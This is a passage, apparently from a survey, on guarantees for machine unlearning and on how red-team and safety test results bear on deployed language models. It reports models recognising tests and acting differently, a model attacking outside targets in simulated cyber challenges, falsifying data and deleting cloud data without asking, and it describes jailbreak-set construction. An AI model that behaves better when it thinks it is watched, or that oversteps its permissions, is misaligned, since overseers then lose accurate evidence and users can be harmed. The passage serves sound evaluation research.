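Exact methods can also fail if people decide what to delete after seeing what the model does. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed this for SISA, a well-known exact method. SISA splits the training data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. When someone deletes an example, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. If people choose all their deletions before training, the result has exactly the same distribution as full retraining, because their choices don't depend on the random split.

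Gupta and colleagues give a simple example in which this fails. Every training example appears twice, and SISA uses three shards. Each model has memorized the labels in its own shard and outputs "don't know" for everything else. The two copies of an example land in different shards with probability 2/3, in which case two of the three models output the label and the vote is correct. If both copies land in the same shard, only one model outputs the label and the majority vote is "don't know". SISA therefore gets about two thirds of the examples right.

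Suppose people delete every example that SISA gets right. Both copies of each remaining example are in the same shard, so SISA gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would use a new random split of the remaining examples and again get about two thirds right. The predictions revealed how the original split had turned out, and people's requests then depended on it, so the original guarantee no longer holds in any useful form.

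The failure also occurs with real neural networks. Gupta and colleagues trained SISA on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections and made the individual models public. A network tends to be overconfident about examples it was trained on, so they guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose model was most confident in the correct label. They deleted the examples they had assigned to half of the shards, then checked whether the models for those shards were less accurate than the others. After full retraining, those models would be less accurate half the time, but with SISA the rate was significantly different.

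Their repair uses differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single input has much effect on what gets published. The protected inputs here are the algorithm's own random choices, such as the split into shards, rather than the training data. Changing one of these choices can alter the probability of any published output by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small extra probability δ. People's deletion requests depend on the random choices only through what the company publishes, so the requests also reveal little about those choices. Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee for requests fixed in advance then extends to adaptive requests, but with k shards it weakens by an amount proportional to ε²k, plus a term that depends on δ.

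Each prediction uses up some of the privacy budget, and when the budget runs out the company has to retrain everything. With a total ε of 0.5, a δ of one in a million and an ε of 0.001 per prediction, Gupta and colleagues' formula allows about 2,260 predictions between full retrainings, which is very few for a public chatbot. They acknowledge that the constants in their theorems won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, however, a modest amount of noise, much less than the theorems require, defeated the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly.

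### What requesters know

Retraining from scratch after every request would avoid the problem caused by SISA's random split, but the choice of deletions would still affect the model that everyone else uses. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) studies how large this effect could be if requesters try to do as much damage as possible. It distinguishes requesters by two properties. Adaptive requesters can see how the model changed after earlier deletions before they choose the next one. Collective requesters know the whole training set, as members of an authors' guild might by pooling information, whereas individual requesters know only their own data and what they can learn from the model.

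To compare them, Cianfarani and Cohen use a model that memorizes the label of each group in its training data and guesses, with 50 percent accuracy, for groups missing from that data. Deleting some of a group's examples has no effect, but deleting all of them makes the model guess for that group. The requesters can make only a limited number of deletions, so they have to find groups that are small in the training data but common in the population.

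Suppose two groups each make up half of the population. The number of training examples from each group is random and independent of the other, with an average of N/2, and requesters can delete N/2 examples in total. For large N, each group is small enough to delete completely about half the time. Collective requesters know the group sizes, so they succeed if at least one group is small enough, which has probability 3/4. Individual requesters must choose a group without knowing the sizes, so they succeed with probability 1/2. Deleting a whole group raises the model's error rate by 25 percentage points, because the model then guesses for half the population. Collective requesters therefore do 1.5 times as much damage on average as individual requesters.

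Adaptivity has a smaller proven effect. Cianfarani and Cohen found an example with three groups in which the best adaptive individual requesters do about 1.064 times as much damage as the best nonadaptive ones. They also prove that adaptivity gives collective requesters no advantage if the company retrains from scratch. The final model then depends only on which examples remain, so someone who knows the whole training set can work out the most damaging deletions in advance.

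Other experiments used a neural network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some requesters chose images to delete at random. Others started with the images that had the highest Shapley values, which measure how much an example adds to accuracy on average when it joins different subsets of the data. The results after 9,000 deletions and full retraining were as follows.

| How requesters chose images | Accuracy on test images |
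|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| Highest Shapley value, ranked once | 81.6% |
| Highest Shapley value, ranked again as deletions proceeded | 62.7% |

Ranking once did little more damage than deleting at random, while ranking again after each round did a further 19 points of damage. This is consistent with the theorem about collective requesters, because the theorem is about the best possible requesters and a single Shapley ranking is only a rule of thumb. It ignores that an image becomes more valuable once similar images have been deleted. Someone with the full training set could run the repeated ranking privately and submit the whole list at once. The 62.7 percent therefore comes mainly from which images were deleted, and reaching it doesn't require anyone to watch the model change.

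The size of the effect also depends on the unlearning method. SCRUB is an approximate method that trains a new copy of the model to imitate the original except on the forget set. With SCRUB, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all, and the repeated ranking made much less difference. Cianfarani and Cohen call their results a proof of concept, since they tested one type of network on one dataset, used approximate Shapley values and gave the company no way to respond. Real requesters will rarely be trying to ruin a model, but evaluations that use random forget sets would miss this kind of damage.

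A company can deal with part of this by recalibrating after each round of deletions, because the old bound was for the previous model. The new bound is valid for the current model however people chose their deletions, as long as the reference cases played no part in training, unlearning or those choices. It still applies only to cases drawn from the reference distribution.

### Guarantees for the forget distribution

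A guarantee about deleted material needs test cases that resemble that material. Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025), in *Conformal Unlearning*, consider forget sets whose members have something in common, such as a class of images or the records of one user. They describe the retained and forgotten material by separate distributions, P_r and P_f, and set a requirement for each:

P_r(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

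P_f(Y ∉ C(X)) ≥ β

C(X) is the model's conformal prediction set for input X, and Y is the right answer. C(X) should usually contain Y for retained material and usually exclude it for forgotten material.

Although the requirements are separate, Alkhatib and colleagues calculate a single cutoff from a calibration set that contains both kinds of material in their natural proportions. If the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, this cutoff guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α over the mixture. The unlearning method, not the calibration, has to produce a high β by raising the nonconformity scores of forgotten material above the cutoff.

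β also has an upper limit. Misses on forgotten material count towards the overall miss rate, so the share of forgotten material multiplied by β can't exceed α. This is the a/g bound again, except that here the misses are wanted. If α is 5 percent and forgotten material makes up 5 percent of cases, the prediction sets can leave out the right answer for all of it. If it makes up 20 percent, they can leave out the right answer for at most a quarter of it.

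These requirements are stricter than matching the retrained model. In one experiment, Alkhatib and colleagues retrained an image classifier without 5 of 100 clusters of similar images. Its prediction sets still contained the right label for 91 percent of the forgotten images. A drop in accuracy can hide this. In a separate test in Alkhatib and colleagues' 2026 paper on output control, retraining cut accuracy on the forget set from 84 to 33 percent but hardly changed how often the prediction sets contained the right label. The same paper includes pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob from an image generator whose training data did not contain him. Retraining would not help someone who wants a model to stop producing such pictures.

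The 2025 paper also introduces an unlearning method, EFFACE, which adjusts the model to meet both requirements directly. The table gives results for 5 forgotten clusters out of 100 when each method worked from images outside the original training set. The percentages are how often the prediction set left out the right label, counting only sets with at most 50 labels.

| Method | Images used for unlearning | Forgotten training images | New images from the same clusters |
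|---|---|---|---|
| AMN | 100% | 12% | 14% |
| SCRUB | 99% | 56% | 56% |
| EFFACE | 97% | 58% | 59% |

All three methods look nearly perfect on the images used for unlearning, but AMN fails on almost everything else. EFFACE is only slightly better than SCRUB here. Its lead was much larger when the methods used the original training images, where it left out the right label for 79 percent of new images, compared with 35 percent for SCRUB. With those training images, SCRUB did no better on the examples used for unlearning than on new ones, but AMN dropped from 100 percent on the examples used for unlearning to 21 percent on new ones. With some methods, a company that tests only on the examples it used for unlearning will greatly overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

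The company therefore needs held-out cases that are exchangeable with the forget set. Alkhatib and colleagues suggest reserving some cases from each class or group when the model is first trained. This works for planned categories, such as a product line that the company may discontinue, but it is much harder for individuals, since few people will have the 299 held-out records needed to rule out a 1 percent failure rate at 95 percent confidence. If a person has only 12 held-out records and the model passes on all of them, the upper limit on the failure rate is 22 percent. Alkhatib and colleagues exclude randomly chosen forget sets because they have no shared characteristic to forget.

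### From prediction sets to chatbot answers

Prediction sets suit classifiers better than chatbots. Alkhatib and colleagues (2026) generalize the two requirements by letting the user choose a grading function, which could score how much private information an answer reveals. An answer is admissible if its grade reaches a threshold. The model must produce admissible answers at least 1 − α of the time on retained material and inadmissible ones at least β of the time on forgotten material. They propose certifying such claims with Learn then Test, which again requires calibration cases from the distribution each claim covers. They also concede that a limit on outputs may not satisfy privacy laws, which mainly regulate how companies process data.

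Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, apply a related idea to language models without changing their parameters. The model drafts an answer, and a second model, the verifier, scores how well it avoids the forbidden information. If the score is too low, the first model tries again using the verifier's comments. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues count how many attempts each calibration prompt needs and use a conformal cutoff on those counts as the maximum. With α at 5 percent, the verifier accepts an answer within that limit for at least 95 percent of new prompts. They report up to 93 percent fewer unlearning errors than earlier methods.

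This guarantee is an average over prompts, and it assumes that the calibration and test prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. It also depends on the verifier. If the verifier is wrong about at most a fraction ε of final answers, and its errors are unrelated to the answers, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that the success rate is at least (1 − α)(1 − ε), or about 90 percent when α and ε are both 5 percent.

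A company has to measure ε on final answers, because each retry gives the verifier another chance to pass a draft that reveals the secret. Suppose every draft reveals the secret and the verifier has an independent 5 percent chance of passing each one. With up to ten attempts, the chance that it passes one is about 40 percent.

### Adversarial probing

The people most interested in a deleted record may be trying to extract it. They won't draw their prompts from the calibration distribution, even if the company built it from held-out cases about the right person. Alkhatib and colleagues (2026) raise this objection themselves and accept it as a substantive limitation. They argue that existing methods for distribution shift can manage it, including versions of conformal prediction that don't require exchangeability.

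That reply is too optimistic for a determined attacker. Those methods only work if we know how the attacker's prompts differ from the calibration prompts, or at least how large the difference can be, and the attacker has no reason to stay within any limit. The attacker can also keep trying. If each prompt has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing the record, a company can truthfully certify a 1 percent leak rate, but someone who tries 100 prompts has a 63 percent chance of extracting the record. An attacker who learns from failed attempts will probably need fewer prompts.

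## Red-team prompts as evidence about deployment

Developers red-team their own models to find such failures before attackers do, and readers may take the published results as evidence about how a model will behave in use.

### How testers build a red-team set

Many prompts come from people or programs that set out to provoke a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI instructed other models to generate prompts that would break earlier GPT models. Testers also keep prompts that have caused failures before. For example, OpenAI built its main set of challenging conversations around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Testers often expand a small collection by paraphrasing prompts or putting different requests into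 the same template.

Keeping only the prompts that succeeded distorts comparisons between models. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on 2 percent of a large pool of prompts, and half of each model's failures are on prompts where the other also fails. If testers keep only the prompts on which the older model failed, the older model fails on all of them and the newer one on half, even though both fail equally often on the full pool. OpenAI notes that its earlier models were bound to do worse on the jailbreak set because the attackers had targeted them. Part of Astra's lead on that set may therefore come from how OpenAI built the set.

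Training can bias the result further. A model trained to refuse one attacker's prompts may have learned to recognize little more than that attacker's style. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each jailbreak test from an attacker whose prompts it had not used in training.

### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person, another model or a simple program) counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often compare these rates when they measure different quantities. Like any harm rate, an attack success rate depends on more than the model. It also depends on how testers combine several attempts at one goal.

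The choice of which prompts to count as harmful can by itself produce a high failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, which had counted models as failing on 31 to 52 percent of them without any attack. One prompt is a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable usage policy. Only one of the ten prompts about political activities was a request for something that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

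The rate also depends on how hard the searcher tries. In one published comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89 percent and an older one 31 percent. But the new method was counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one got a single response per prompt. The 58-point gap is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

The judge adds errors of its own. If the true success rate is r, and the judge flags a share t of harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones, the expected observed rate is

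t × r + f × (1 − r).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful responses 50 percent of the time and a judge is 80 percent accurate on each. The judge flags 76 percent of harmful and 16 percent of harmless responses from the first system, but 90 and 30 percent from the second, so the observed rates are 46 and 60 percent. Such differences occur in practice. For instance, two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

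When a harm is rare, false alarms can make up most of its estimated rate. If the true rate is 0.1 percent and the judge flags 90 percent of harmful responses and 1 percent of harmless ones, the observed rate is about 1.1 percent, and more than nine in ten flags are wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

### How much a clean result says

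Often the judge flags nothing. The rule of three puts an upper limit on the harm rate in that case, but Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. Suppose the harm rate is either p or half of p. A run of n independent prompts without a failure is less likely under the higher rate, by the factor

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Λ is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the odds after the test. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 percent, a clean run on all of them gives Λ = 0.07, so someone who began with even odds should give the higher rate a probability of about 7 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

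Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean run on all of them, and no relabelling or aggregation of the results can make it stronger. To shrink the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value, a tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)].

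The table gives Kaur's results and the number of clean prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5 percent. False certification means that a model with a true harm rate of p completes the test without a failure.

| Aim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
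| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With 520 prompts, the chance of false certification is 0.5 percent if the harm rate is 1 percent, but 59.4 percent if it is 0.1 percent. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, still too few to bring that chance below 5 percent at the lower rate.

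The right τ depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model does L times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds of the higher rate are O, the developer should release the model only if Λ is at most 1/(L × O). A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay therefore needs the bottom row of the table.

Some harms are too rare for this approach. If anyone can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 0.0014 percent. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, falls below that rate, since nobody has good estimates. Developers would need other kinds of evidence for a category that does. They could also adopt a stricter scoring rule that counts borderline answers, which raises p, but the claim would then cover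 borderline answers too.

Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether, and the table supports this for common harms. But one of Kaur's arguments is weaker than it sounds. Kaur says that with 520 prompts and p at 1 percent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But a single failure would also favour the safer hypothesis, because we would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one. By Kaur's formulas, a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent, and below that range the failure is stronger evidence.

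Comparing two models takes many more prompts than certifying one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23 percent.

### Clustered prompts and adaptive campaigns

These calculations assume independent trials, but prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

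1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives an effective sample size. If ρ is 1, as in the earlier case of 30 prompts rephrased 100 times each, the design effect is 100 and the 3,000 prompts are worth 30.

Much weaker correlation still matters. Suppose 520 prompts form 20 families of 26, with ρ at 0.1. The design effect is 3.5, so the set provides about as much information as 149 independent prompts. Kaur warns that putting this number into the formulas for clean results is only a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate. With an average harm rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of false certification is 59 percent if the prompts are independent, about 78 percent under the beta-binomial model, and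 86 percent under the rough approximation.

Published results often leave out what readers need to make this correction. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Of 328 test prompts, four led to a response that Anthropic's scoring rated worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for prompts. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate for those because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

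An adaptive campaign has even fewer independent trials. If a red-teamer sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on the previous answers, the prompts aren't independent draws from one distribution, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a new campaign with a different person or random seed and no information from the first. Counting 100 failed prompts as independent trials would wrongly put the 95 percent upper limit on the harm rate at 3 percent. One failed campaign only shows, at the same confidence, that similar campaigns succeed less than 95 percent of the time.

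### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

One failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is safe if such campaigns nearly always succeed against unsafe models and rarely succeed against safe ones. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur's illustrative figures give the following results.

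| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Failed campaigns | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 |

All three rows have the same attack success rate against unsafe models. In the last row, though, a failed campaign provides no evidence, because it's as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. In the first row, when p is 0.1 percent, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed set. Developers who want stronger evidence about rare harms should look for attacks that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones instead of adding more prompts of the same kind.

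A developer can estimate q₁ by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be safe enough. If the developer can only put an upper limit on q₀, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious answer.

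A red-team campaign that can distinguish between kinds of model helps the tester decide which kind this one is, but it doesn't measure how often users will encounter harm, which also depends on what they ask.

### From the test set to ordinary traffic

A model can pass a test and still fail on every prompt of a kind that the test set almost never contains. Such prompts could make up nearly all deployment traffic, so Kaur concludes that a clean result on the test distribution P_S puts no upper limit on the harm rate under the deployment distribution P_T unless the tester assumes some link between the two.

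For example, the tester might assume that each kind of prompt is equally likely to cause harm in both settings, and that no kind is more than ten times as common in traffic as in the test set. The harm rate on traffic is then at most ten times the rate under P_S. After 520 test prompts with no harm, the 95 percent upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57 percent for the test distribution and 5.7 percent for traffic. Without a cap on how much more common a kind of prompt can be in traffic, the upper limit for traffic could be anything up to 100 percent.

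Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set, which has 400 prompts, to 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. A measure based on a neural network's representation of meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055.

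These ratios of more than three to one partly reflect how narrow the benchmarks are, since texts about any one subject would resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. Kaur also measured distances between whole distributions, and by that measure the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries. So agreement between them wouldn't show that either represents traffic. Text distances also don't measure how much the harm rate differs.

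Kaur adds that the comparison covers only ordinary use. Real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, and a benchmark could resemble those attacks, as its designers intend, even if it is far from ordinary queries. Testing this would require a large collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

The Astra card says of OpenAI's main set of challenging conversations, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI used the same words for the earlier GPT-5.6. The Astra card gives similar warnings about its jailbreak tests, its tests for users under 18, and a set of conversations selected because users had flagged them for factual errors, the outcome being measured.

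OpenAI also ran a test much closer to random sampling. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent, and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step of each. Another model simulated the responses of software tools. An automated monitor then flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra on 34 tasks (0.063 percent) and Sol on 73 (0.135 percent).

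By contrast, in workplace tests designed to invite mistakes, Astra caused an unintended outcome 3.0 percent of the time with its default instructions. The two figures count different kinds of behaviour, so their ratio wouldn't give a correction factor. The simulation also has selection problems. OpenAI included only tasks that used a tool and whose files it could reconstruct, and it warns that employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

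### Models that recognise a test

Even with the right mix of prompts, a test can misestimate harm if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently. Correcting for covariate shift requires each type of input to have the same harm rate in testing and in use. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2 percent of sensitive requests in ordinary use, but recognises 40 percent of sensitive test prompts as tests and always answers those safely. The measured harm rate for sensitive requests will be 1.2 percent, and knowing exactly how common such requests are in traffic won't correct the 0.8-percentage-point underestimate.

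A model can recognise a test only from something in its input, so a tester could in principle record every such clue. The harm rate given the full input would then be the same in testing and deployment. But the test set might contain no inputs that look like real use, in which case the overlap assumption fails instead and there are no relevant test results to reweight.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper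 bound on how well models detect tests unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly.

In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness on 9.6 percent of tasks and Sol's on 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Using real tasks therefore didn't make the simulation fully convincing, although the comparison is inexact because the original traffic came from a mix of models. OpenAI also asked a model to pick the real trajectory from a pair, and it wrongly chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

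A model can be aware that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning text. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for this awareness inside the model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

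That effect is hard to measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results. In one study, stated awareness had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved. In another, it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark, and in a third, reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. Some researchers try to isolate the effect by altering a model's internal activations. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that such a change may affect refusal directly, because awareness and refusal overlap inside the model.

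A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in reality. The institute is running further experiments to find out whether that was the case.

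Larger samples don't solve this problem. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. For this reason, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a model decides that it's being tested and follows one strategy throughout, so all its answers together can't reveal more about its safety than that strategy does.

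One partial check is to compare models only on cases where neither appears aware of being tested. When OpenAI did this in the Codex simulation, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer on all tasks. So stated awareness probably doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though unstated awareness might. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that auditors look for signs that a model recognised the test and narrow the safety claim accordingly, instead of reporting a score as if it applied to deployment.

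### What red teaming can prove

A failure that someone finds by searching shows that the model can fail, even if the failure isn't representative. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism, calling it a kind of "existence proof" that can reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

Random sampling is a very poor way to find rare failures. If one prompt in a million triggers a failure, a tester would need about 3 million random prompts for a 95 percent chance of including one that does. A skilled red-teamer might find one in an afternoon. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability reliably reproduces the failure, while the procedure has a 1 percent chance of reporting a failure from a model without it. By Kaur's reasoning, a reproduced failure then multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. A clean run on random prompts would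 barely change those odds, because a model with the capability would probably pass too. Experts can also check a single failure by hand, which removes much of the uncertainty about the judge.

For some decisions, a developer only needs to know that a failure can happen. A developer doesn't need to know how often users will come across working instructions for a weapon by accident before fixing the model, because anyone who wants the instructions will look for them. When the developer does need a rate, they can use the failures that red-teamers found to decide which kinds of traffic to sample more heavily.

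## Importance weighting of a selected test set

Developers can sometimes use a selected test set to estimate the harm rate on ordinary traffic. In the chatbot example, ordinary requests make up 99 percent of traffic but only 10 percent of the test set, so the testers can count each ordinary result more heavily and each sensitive result less. To do this, they multiply each result by its importance weight, w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x), which is how many times more likely the input is in the target (the traffic) than in the source (the test set).

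### Why weighting works

Let h be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let r_S(x) and r_T(x) be the probability of harm for input x in the source and in the target. The target harm rate, E_T[h], turns out to be a weighted average over the source:

1. E_T[h] = Σ p_T(x) r_T(x). This is the definition of the target harm rate, summed over all inputs.
2. E_T[h] = Σ p_T(x) r_S(x). This step needs covariate shift, which makes r_T(x) equal to r_S(x).
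3. E_T[h] = Σ p_S(x) w(x) r_S(x). This step needs overlap. It replaces p_T(x) with p_S(x) w(x), which is impossible for an input that occurs in the target but never in the source, because its weight would require dividing by zero.
4. E_T[h] = E_S[w h], the average of w × h over the source.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves the identity for any loss with a finite average, so it also holds for severity scores.

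If the covariate shift assumption fails, as it does when a chatbot behaves better on prompts it recognises as tests, even perfect weights give the wrong risk estimate.

### Two estimators

The plain estimator multiplies each outcome by its weight and divides by the number of cases:

(1/n) Σ w_i h_i

With exact weights, the plain estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many test sets equals the target harm rate, θ. For independent draws, its variance is (E_S[w²h²] − θ²)/n. Because this formula squares the weights, a few large ones can account for nearly all the variance. The estimate can also exceed 100 percent. Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from a source in which 10 percent are ordinary, and get 110 ordinary ones. If the model fails on every prompt, the estimate is 109.9 percent.

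The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead:

Σ w_i h_i / Σ w_i

This estimate always stays between 0 and 100 percent, and the tester needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor. But it has a bias of about −E_S[w²(h − θ)]/n, which shrinks as the test set grows. Its variance is about E_S[w²(h − θ)²]/n. With 1,000 random draws in the chatbot example, the bias is about 0.0002 percentage points. If the tester instead uses exactly 100 ordinary and 900 sensitive prompts, the weights add up to exactly 1,000, so the two estimators agree.

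The plain and self-normalised estimates disagree badly when overlap fails. Suppose the testers had run only sensitive prompts, each with a weight of 0.01. The plain estimate would average 0.02 percent, which is correct only if ordinary requests never cause harm, while the self-normalised estimate would average 2 percent, which is correct only if they are as risky as sensitive ones. The average weight would reveal the problem, since it should be close to 1 when there is overlap but here is 0.01, the share of traffic that the test set covers.

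### What the weighted test set is worth

In the actual test set, each of the 100 ordinary prompts has a weight of 0.99/0.10 = 9.9, and each of the 900 sensitive prompts has a weight of 0.01/0.90 = 0.0111. The expected estimate is

0.10 × 9.9 × 0.01% + 0.90 × 0.0111 × 2% = 0.0299%,

which is the true rate on traffic, compared with 1.80 percent without weights.

The effective sample size, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², is the usual measure of how much weighting reduces precision. Here it is 1,000² / 9,801, or about 102. The 900 sensitive prompts add almost nothing to it because they represent only 1 percent of traffic.

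*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) calls this formula a heuristic. It uses only the weights, so it gives the same answer for every kind of harm. In the chatbot example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.099 percentage points, about what 300 random requests would give. This is better than the formula's 102 suggests because two thirds of the harm comes from sensitive requests, which the test set covers well. A random sample of 1,000 requests would still give a smaller standard error, 0.055 points.

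The standard error also doesn't show how uneven the results are. Together, the 100 ordinary prompts have about a 1 percent chance of producing any harmful output. If one of them does, it adds 9.9/1,000, or 0.99 percentage points, to the estimate, about 33 times the true rate. In the other 99 percent of test sets, the estimate comes from the sensitive prompts alone and averages 0.02 percent.

A tester who sees 18 sensitive failures and no ordinary ones would calculate a 95 percent interval of about 0.011 to 0.029 percent, which just misses the true rate. The interval is too narrow because the tester estimates the variance from the observed failures, and none of those has a large weight. An exact limit shows that no failures in 100 ordinary prompts is compatible with a harm rate of up to 2.95 percent on those prompts, so the rate on all traffic could be almost 3 percent.

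### Estimating unknown weights

Testers often don't know how likely each input is in either distribution. They can still estimate the weights if they have a sample of inputs from the target, and they don't need to know the outcomes for those inputs. One method is to mix the two samples and train a classifier to predict which one each input came from. If c(x) is the predicted probability that x came from the target, and the samples contain n_S source and n_T target inputs, then

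w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

The second fraction is the odds that the input came from the target, and the first corrects for the sample sizes. Suppose the developer adds 10,000 random requests from traffic to the 1,000 test prompts. The mixture contains 9,900 ordinary requests from traffic and 100 ordinary test prompts, so c is 0.99 for ordinary inputs and the odds are 99. Multiplying by 1,000/10,000 gives the correct weight, 9.9. For sensitive inputs, c is 0.1 and the weight is 0.0111. The correction factor cancels in the self-normalised estimator, so it can be left out there.

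The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1. If c for ordinary inputs were 0.995 instead of 0.99, their weight would roughly double to 19.9. Tibshirani and colleagues tried a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. In about 2 percent of cases it gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Their prediction intervals were about as reliable with estimated weights as with the true weights, though their data had only five features.

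Kernel mean matching avoids the classifier. It chooses the weights directly, so that the weighted source resembles the target on average. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are and implicitly describes each input x by a list of features, φ(x). Given source inputs x_i and target inputs z_j, the method minimises

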